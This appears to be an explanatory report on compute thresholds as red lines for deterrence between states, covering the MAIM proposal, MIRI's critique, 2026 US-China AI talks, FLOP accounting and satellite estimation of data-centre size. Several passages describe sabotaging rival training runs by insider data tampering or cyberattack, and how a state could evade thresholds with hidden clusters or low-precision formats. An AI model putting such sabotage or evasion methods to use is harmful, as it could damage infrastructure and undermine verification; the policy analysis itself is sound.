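# Training Compute and Cluster Size as Triggers for Deterrence Between States

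## Deterrence triggers and the units of computing power

Deterrence is the use of threats to keep another party from doing something. Its best-known form is nuclear, but in the past few years several writers on AI have proposed using it to keep rival states from trying to build AI so capable that it would upset the balance of power. Developers make such systems by running vast amounts of arithmetic on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. A government that feared a rival's AI could threaten to hack the data centre, cut its power or, at the extreme, bomb it.

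A *deterrence trigger* is an observable event or quantity that brings a threatened response from a rival once a state reaches it. Foreign governments cannot easily inspect an AI model, so attention has focused on what is needed to make one: the number of operations in a training run, the number of chips working together, and the electricity they draw. People in the field call all of this *compute*, and a *compute threshold* is a stated amount above which some rule or response applies.

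### The parts of a deterrent threat

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a useful breakdown of deterrence. MIRI is a research group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt the race to smarter-than-human AI. In deterrence, one state, the deterrer, wants to keep another from taking some action. The deterrer announces a red line, which serves as the trigger, and threatens to harm the other state if it crosses that line. For example, the United States tries to deter China from launching a large-scale attack on Taiwan. The red line, which Washington leaves partly unspoken, is the start of that attack, and the threat is military intervention and severe economic damage. Beijing has to believe that the United States can carry out this threat and would do so despite the harm to itself. The damage must also outweigh whatever China hopes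 to gain.

A threat can work by denial or by punishment, and the difference affects where a trigger should be set. *Denial* makes the unwanted action likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. *Punishment* leaves the action possible but makes the actor worse off for taking it; sanctions after an invasion are the usual example. MIRI, drawing on the strategist Michael Mazarr, notes that many consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment, though it may not deter anyone unless it makes failure nearly certain.

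A state can try to deter a rival's AI project through denial, such as wrecking a training run, or through punishment, such as attacking the rival's ports because it trained a model. Denial requires the deterring state to spot the project while there is still something to wreck, which pushes the trigger towards an early stage of the work. Punishment could in principle wait, but if the new AI is as powerful as the advocates of deterrence fear, its owner may by then be impossible to punish.

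### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied this kind of reasoning to AI and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares strike first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt ran Google for a decade, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

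Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if a state racing to build it loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may gain weapons that neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces, for instance by locating their submarines or shooting down their missiles. Either outcome threatens the rivals, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project before it finishes. They present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) partly as a description of the great powers' current situation and partly as a regime that needs to be maintained.

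The sabotage would escalate in steps. The first is espionage, and the second is covert interference, such as an insider tampering with the training data or hackers degrading a run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary. They want each side to know the steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

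Data centres matter to the scheme because they are exposed. No current defence protects one above ground from hypersonic missiles. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Burying it would also make later expansion very hard, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable. They suggest understandings against fortifying them, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They would also put the largest sites far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to spare civilians in an attack.

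Transparency lets a state see what its rival's facilities are doing, which makes it less likely to attack a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, and they compare the arrangement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries accepted unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. They also speculate that AI inspectors could read a facility's code on site and report only whether it was building a forbidden model. They add that such inspections could help in a far future when AI development is less centralised or needs less compute, which implies that a facility's size will not always be a good guide to what it is doing.

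The chapter on deterrence by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't specify an amount of compute at which sabotage should begin. Elsewhere, they list the definition of escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, the open-ended kind that no technical fix settles. They do argue for compute as a measure of AI, but in their chapter on keeping chips away from terrorists and pariah states. There they cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests, and they stress that chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that governments can track. A supporter of compute triggers could use both points, but the correlation is weaker support than it looks, because a fixed threshold also requires the relation between compute and capability to stay the same over time.

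The line they do propose is an activity they call an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Hendrycks later gave thousands of AIs doing such research as an example of a red line, and predicted that the effort would run for months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

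### Seven conditions for success

MIRI tested MAIM against a checklist, which in paraphrase runs as follows:

1. The deterred state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly.
4. The deterrer is credibly able to carry out its threat.
5. The deterrer is credibly willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the deterred state stands to gain.
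7. The deterred state responds to costs and benefits.

Ability, will, cost and responsiveness would be in doubt wherever the threshold was set, and MIRI doubts several of them. It expects sabotage to slow an AI project without stopping it, since developers watch a training run closely and can restore a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises described in the MIRI essay, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and AI progress slowed but continued, though MIRI admits that the sample is limited. If sabotage only delays a project, a state that believes its survival is at stake may race anyway. The deterring state then has to fall back on punishment, which carries a higher risk of war.

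The conditions on avoidance, monitoring and communication concern only the threshold itself, and a compute trigger must meet all three. A state must not be able to get the dangerous AI while staying under the threshold, a rival must be able to tell from outside that the state has crossed it, and the two governments must be able to state the threshold so that both understand it the same way.

MIRI thinks that automated AI research is a poor trigger for deterrence. It comes very late, so the *breakout time*, the time a state would need to get from permitted activity to the forbidden result, could be too short for anyone to notice and respond. It also has no sharp beginning. AI already speeds up AI researchers' work, each new model speeds it up somewhat more, and a state could advance in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack.

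Setting the trigger slightly earlier, at models merely capable of automated research, does not help much. A model intended for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research, and even its developers cannot predict how good it will be. They can also extend its abilities after the main training ends. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this at a distance. Inspections would make the job easier, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular because the deterrer needs a believable threat to obtain inspections and needs the inspections to know when the threat applies.

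MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of frontier AI compute in data centres. Chip factories and big data centres are physical, so a government can act against them before a dangerous model exists. MIRI's essay opens with a precursor to the idea, a 2023 TIME article in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium and said that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI offers its proposal as a direction for further work and doesn't specify a number of chips or a design for monitoring.

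It does acknowledge that some of the benefits of advanced AI would be delayed. How serious a drawback this is depends on the purpose of deterrence. MIRI wants to forestall advanced AI development altogether, so it loses little if the threshold also covers commercial projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter destabilising projects while ordinary AI services continue undisturbed. For them, an early threshold creates the danger that a state will mistake a commercial data centre for a bid for dominance.

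### Whether the line must be precise

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in September 2025. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.) They reject the claim that MAIM lacks red lines and name fully automated AI research as one. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI without human help, they argue, disruption would clearly be warranted. Critics also object that such a process could move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

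Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping how a rival perceives risk, so they argue that it does not depend on precise lines stated in advance. Deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks can also shape that perception. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival appears willing to test the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that rely on words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja agree, however, that a threat tied to a term as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape anyone's expectations. Governments would begin with a rough line and sharpen it in talks. If talks failed, the rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

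This answer works well for communication but does much less for monitoring. When a power grid goes down, everybody knows, and the only open question is whether the damage was bad enough to provoke retaliation. Automated AI researchers working inside a data centre produce no such visible effect. The deterring state may be unsure both where its line lies and whether the rival has crossed it, and keeping the line vague does not help it detect a crossing. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this when they say that, if recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, inspections and verification could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. On that point they are closer to MIRI than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both would need something that a rival can observe before the automated research begins, and compute is the obvious candidate.

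### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two states that most of this writing is about, discussed AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. Expectations were low at first. As President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began in late September, President Donald Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The visit nonetheless produced two agreements, one to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and the other to set up a channel through which the governments can contact each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".

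Neither announcement is precise. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned at the same time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had by then said that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

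Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. A day later, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

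None of these statements contains a compute threshold, whether in operations, chips or power, or a threat to respond to a rival's AI project. The rule Bessent described is the closest to a red line, but it governs how armed forces use AI, regardless of the system's size or how it was trained. A trigger for denial has to work earlier than an incident channel, which is for trouble that has already begun. The two governments could still use the channel and the dialogue to clarify their red lines, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

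The pressure Washington does apply targets hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. These export controls slow a rival's AI programme, but they apply all the time and set no threshold for China to stay below.

### The units

A government that wanted a compute trigger would have to choose a unit, and people often confuse two of the main ones because their names are so similar. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small quantities. FLOP measure the total work in a training run. *FLOP/s*, or floating-point operations per second, measure the speed of a chip or a group of chips.

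Many analysts use Nvidia's H100 chip as a yardstick. Its top speed is about 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 binary digits. At that speed, one H100 would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 85 billion billion operations, in a day. Real workloads run slower, and the share of top speed they reach is called their *utilisation*.

Companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, a unit equal to the computing speed of one H100 chip. For example, 50,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 100,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is based only on arithmetic speed, so it leaves out differences in memory and in how quickly chips pass data to one another. Those connections matter because a *cluster* is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task. If a country spread the same chips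 across a hundred unconnected buildings, it would have just as many H100-equivalents, but its largest cluster would be much smaller.

The remaining terms describe what the chips are doing. In *pretraining*, the large first stage of training, a model learns general patterns from data. *Post-training* adapts the pretrained model, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce output, such as answering a customer's question or doing research for a laboratory. The same chips can often do all three. A limit on the FLOP in a pretraining run would leave out much of the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, because thousands of AIs doing research would be copies of a trained model running inference and launching experiments.

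The candidate quantities have different weaknesses under MIRI's tests. A figure in FLOP is easy to write into a threat and is fairly closely tied to what makes a model capable, but the count is kept in the operator's own records, which satellites cannot photograph. Chips have to be housed in buildings, which a rival can look for. Electricity use may be easier still to detect, but it is the least informative about AI, because a rival cannot tell from it whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A state can avoid a trigger based on any of these quantities by finding a more efficient training method or copying somebody else's model. A rival that has located a cluster and counted its chips still knows only how fast the cluster could run. To estimate how much compute went into training, it must also work out how long the chips ran and how close they came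 to full speed.

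## From chips and time to training operations

Four quantities determine how many operations go into a training run:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second, so the cluster's peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and its actual speed is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It therefore performs 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Half as many chips would take 58 days.

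An outside observer can get a wide range of answers from the same formula. Suppose a foreign intelligence service knows that a site has been running 100,000 H100s for 90 days. If the chips averaged 20% of their FP16 speed, they performed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer used a shorter number format, which doubles an H100's speed, and the chips averaged 50% of that speed, they performed 7.7 × 10²⁶. The service could not tell whether the rival had crossed a red line of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also have to find out whether the chips were training one model, several or none.

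*FLOP caps* limit the operations someone may use, and *hardware caps* limit the speed of the chips they may have. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers could respond to such caps by using their operations more efficiently or running their hardware for longer. A rival can check a hardware cap more easily, but a FLOP cap is more closely tied to the resulting model, which is what matters. A proposal that contains both caps also implies how long the largest permitted cluster would take to use up the permitted operations.

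### The limits in published proposals

The most specific numbers come from proposed international agreements, which were not written as deterrence triggers. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to setting such triggers. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower limit for further training of existing models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. If diplomacy and sanctions failed against a violator, coalition members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work.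 Scher and colleagues add that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable, which strengthens deterrence by denial.

The limit is a little below the compute used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). People could keep using those models but could not train new ones at that scale. In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require. It argues that this uncertainty calls for a low limit, just as a driver heading towards a cliff in fog should brake.

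*A Narrow Path* (2025) is a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to contain the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. According to the comparison of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the plan would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and computing speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An earlier paper, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), recommended a global cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". The thousandfold difference between two plans that share an author suggests that these limits are based more on judgements about risk and politics than on measurements of danger.

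Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also proposes a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than any model had used at the time. (Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.) The total would include preparing the data and fine-tuning the model, but not trial versions that people had examined and discarded. Aguirre's other cap, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, applies to inference rather than to training clusters, so it restricts how fast a finished AI system may run. The essay also proposes oversight of hardware above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. A tightly networked cluster above that speed would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.

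Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP to a fourth plan, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The earlier paper is less definite. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP, along with 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster, as examples of figures in regulatory proposals that would "trigger higher scrutiny", and treats the choice of number as something for experts to revisit.

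| Proposal | Training limit | Oversight begins | Speed figure | In H100s | Time to reach the training limit at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents, the most allowed outside monitored facilities | 16 | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, prohibited above this | about 10,000 | 3.2 years |
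| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, for inference only | about 100,000 | 116 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | at the same figure | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as an example | about 100,000 | 28 hours |

About 10,000 H100s have a combined FP16 peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that speed, a cluster needs 10²⁷ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁸ seconds, or 3.2 years, to perform 10²⁷ operations. All the times assume peak speed. At 40% utilisation they would be two and a half times as long, so MIRI's two years would become five.

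### How much warning the limits would give

A state that wants to stop a rival's training run before it finishes has at most the time in the last column, if the rival obeys the hardware limit and runs its chips at full FP16 speed. In that time the state has to notice the run, decide that it is dangerous and act. Two years is a generous amount of time for this, and MIRI observes that a run of 730 days on 16 H100s "would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected".

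Under *A Narrow Path*, the limit on cluster speed would constrain a developer well before the limit on training compute. A cluster running at a peak speed of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the most the plan allows, performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, less than a third of the 10²⁷ permitted for training. A state that wanted to reach 10²⁷ operations quickly would therefore build a larger cluster than the plan allows, and a rival is more likely to detect the cluster than to count the operations. The cluster limit could serve as the trigger, with the training limit as a backstop.

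Warning time shrinks if a state cheats on hardware. By secretly linking ten clusters of 10,000 H100s each, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days instead of the 3.2 years one cluster would need. MIRI's lower training limit is easier to break in secret because doing so takes far fewer chips. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days at peak speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation, and Scher and colleagues consider it unclear whether states could find a data centre that small. To be useful, warning of such a cluster would have to come earlier, while the rival was buying and installing the chips.

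Known large data centres create a similar problem. A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could exceed MIRI's limit in seven hours. The draft treaty would prohibit such a run, and inspectors with continuing access to the chips would check that nobody started one. A state relying on deterrence alone would have no inspectors there and could hardly detect the run in time to sabotage it. It would have to choose between a much higher FLOP limit and a trigger based on the data centre's existence.

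Aguirre's limits give less protection than the 116 days suggest, since the speed cap does not cover training. A million H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. The permission system would give notice, since a training cluster would need repeated permission to keep running. Aguirre wants an international agency to receive reports of the computing done, so that other states would not depend entirely on the host government's word. Without that agency, they would again have to estimate utilisation and running time from outside.

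The bottom row of the table combines two examples that Al Ramiah and colleagues present separately. But if a government adopted both limits, a cluster at the hardware limit could exceed the training limit in little more than a day.

### Number formats

The operations in these totals can use different number formats. FP16 uses 16 bits per number, while shorter formats such as FP8 and FP4 use eight and four. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 is about twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, and some newer chips double their speed again in FP4. A developer can therefore perform more operations on the same chips in the same time by switching to a shorter format, and an observer outside the building would see no difference.

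Two governments could agree on MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and still disagree about whether a training run broke it, because they could count low-precision operations differently. Suppose a developer performs 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in FP8. The run exceeds the limit if each operation counts in full, but it is allowed if an 8-bit operation counts as half of a 16-bit one, which brings the total to 7.5 × 10²³.

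Scher and colleagues deal with this by requiring both the actual number of operations and their FP16 equivalent, and using whichever is higher. Operations in FP8 or FP4 then count in full, so a developer cannot reduce the total by choosing a shorter format. Choosing a longer format, such as the 32-bit FP32, doesn't reduce it either. If one FP32 operation is treated as equivalent to two in FP16, it counts twice.

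The rule is cautious because it counts an FP4 operation the same as an FP16 one, even though the FP4 operation is less precise. A developer who relied on FP4 might therefore reach the limit with a weaker model. Measuring how much weaker would require training otherwise identical models in different formats and comparing them.

The draft instead measures hardware by *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each value. For an H100 in FP16, that is 989 trillion × 16. In FP8, the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so the result is practically the same. A chip's rating therefore stays stable across formats, but 16 H100-equivalents can perform more operations in a shorter format without exceeding the hardware limit.

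Scher and colleagues' estimate of two years assumes that chips run FP8 at 50% utilisation, which is as fast as FP16 at peak speed. Chips with the same rating that ran FP4 at 50% would need only one year, halving the warning time without anyone adding a chip or breaking a rule. A government that wanted to preserve the two years would have to calculate training time for the fastest format developers can train in, and revise the hardware limit when that format changed.

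Aguirre would have standards bodies set the counting rules, starting with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For deterrence, the two governments would need to agree on the rules before either made a threat. If they disagreed about which number format to use, their totals could differ by a factor of two on H100s, or four on chips that support FP4.

### Thresholds in domestic law

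Some governments already use compute thresholds, but for regulation rather than deterrence. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, they determine which models are subject to legal requirements such as reporting and evaluations. A developer that crosses a threshold must meet the additional requirements but can continue training.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach that threshold in under three days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still gave 10²⁵ as the EU's threshold in April 2026 and cited a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. The European Commission can change the threshold, but the Act contains no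 formula for doing so automatically.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and includes later fine-tuning in the total, as a commenter on MIRI's post pointed out. The commenter also saw political pressure on the EU's rules, from plans to simplify them, and on SB 53, from an executive order by President Trump. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set federal reporting thresholds for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and for clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had very fast internal connections. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025.

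The legal thresholds would make poor red lines, even though they are public and companies already have to track their compute against them. Developers of leading models were already using roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the comparison in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. A state that threatened to sabotage every run above the European threshold would therefore be threatening ordinary commercial work. MIRI's commenter suspected that regulators had based their thresholds on political feasibility more than on an analysis of safety, and MIRI largely agreed.

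The laws also depend on information that a rival does not have. Ansari points out that the European and American rules relied on developers and cloud companies to report their own compute, with no independent technical way to check the figures. A foreign government, unlike a domestic regulator, cannot demand records or penalise a company that lies.

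## What satellites and power records reveal about data centres

Large data centres are easy to spot in satellite images, so a foreign government without a company's records can still find them and roughly estimate their size. The images show almost nothing about what a data centre is running, which the government would need to know to apply a trigger based on a training run.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has done the most detailed public work of this kind. Its Frontier Data Centers project estimates the power and chips at large AI sites from commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the procedure. Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas where OpenAI runs its models, is a good example to follow.

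### From an image to a number of chips

Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company announcements, social media or other people's databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

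Next they check that the building isn't a warehouse or a factory. Modern AI data centres have cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup diesel generators along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby. Other buildings may have one of these, but few have all three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds a useful negative sign: a huge building with nothing but trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. (The Federation has long used satellite images to study nuclear facilities.)

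The cooling equipment is the most informative feature, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and something has to carry that heat out of the building. At Abilene the images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI recognised as air-cooled chillers. It has collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and uses them to predict how much heat a unit can remove from the number and width of its fans and the space it takes up. The next step is a formula:

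IT power = heat each unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

*IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The overhead exists because the chillers also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and by 1.4 for most others, unless it has better information.

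Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building at Abilene, some from the chillers, some from the chips and some from direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW), and it settled on 147 MW. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power at 103 MW per building, or 824 MW for all eight.

The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. Epoch AI estimates that the first building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which works out at roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and networking. Each B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the building is equivalent to 127,000 H100s and the campus to just over a million. If all the campus's chips were used to train one model at 40% utilisation in FP16, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days.

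### How far off the estimate could be

Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its estimates of IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate of 824 MW from cooling equipment alone would then imply a likely range of 590 to 1,150 MW, or about 730,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents with Abilene's chips. Manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, though Epoch AI has not seen any that large in practice. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same comparisons.

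Abilene is also an easy case because Crusoe, the company that built it, had published the figure of 103 MW per building. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW, exactly six times 103. The match is good evidence about Abilene but a weak test of the cooling model, since both numbers came from companies involved in the project. A government studying a secretive rival might have little to go on besides the chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

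Mistaking one kind of cooler for another causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible amount for a building of that size. Even an analyst who identifies the coolers correctly can overestimate how much power the computers use, because a company may install far more cooling than its computers need. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven towers and calculated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat, almost exactly what a permit implied. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power for each building there.

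The type of chip can affect a data centre's computing power more than any of this. Epoch AI estimates that Omaha's first building, which opened in 2024, added 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which opened in mid-2026 with the same 79 MW, added 111,000, and a fifth planned for 2028 would add about 400,000. The tenfold difference between the first and fifth comes entirely from newer chips, which satellites can't see. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a building contains, it infers the type from records of the owner's chip purchases and assumes that the chips go into service about three months after the sale.

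### Watching a site go up

Satellite images are most useful during construction. At Abilene, workers began clearing land for the first two buildings by the end of May 2024, and the first building opened around late September 2025. A rival would have had about 16 months to notice the project and decide how to respond, whereas a training run on a finished cluster of that size would take days.

Images can also expose false claims. In April 2025 the data-centre company Khazna announced that it had completed the steel structures of its new site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image taken that month and found that the foundations were still unfinished. The same month, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had been offered permits for 15.

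It is harder to tell when a finished building starts operating. In March 2026 Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete, but Epoch AI saw fewer cars parked there than at the first two and did not yet count the newer pair as operating. A month later Oracle reported operating power that matched only two buildings. The date for the last two buildings, 1 November, is extrapolated from how long the third took. The newest satellite image listed for the site is from July, so about a quarter of the million H100-equivalents depends on a guess about the pace of work.

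Most of the world's data centres get less attention than Abilene. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because the project concentrates on big sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them American, and relies on permits that many countries don't publish.

### How small a site can be found

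The *detection floor* is the size of the smallest facility a rival can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten place it at about 10 MW, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They argue that the outward signs of a data centre fade quickly below that size, mainly because the cooling at smaller sites is less unusual.

| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Typical cooling | How common such equipment is on US commercial buildings |
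|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Packaged air conditioning: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

The largest of these sites use cooling towers that are only economic above 5 to 10 MW. Such towers normally serve very large buildings, but 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, so a big array of towers next to such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 looks like a shipping container with air conditioning.

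The building statistics support this argument unevenly. They are strongest for the container, whose cooling resembles that of nearly half of American commercial buildings. They are less decisive than they look for the largest site. If 3% of smaller buildings have cooling towers, a search of a million of them would turn up 30,000, and an analyst would still have to separate the tall arrays on the ground from ordinary rooftop units. The overall figure doesn't help for the middle-sized site, because 3% of buildings have central chillers, the same share as smaller buildings with towers. The chillers are unremarkable because hospitals and hotels of similar size have them too. All these numbers describe American buildings, and a rival's cities may look different.

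Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed the only four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

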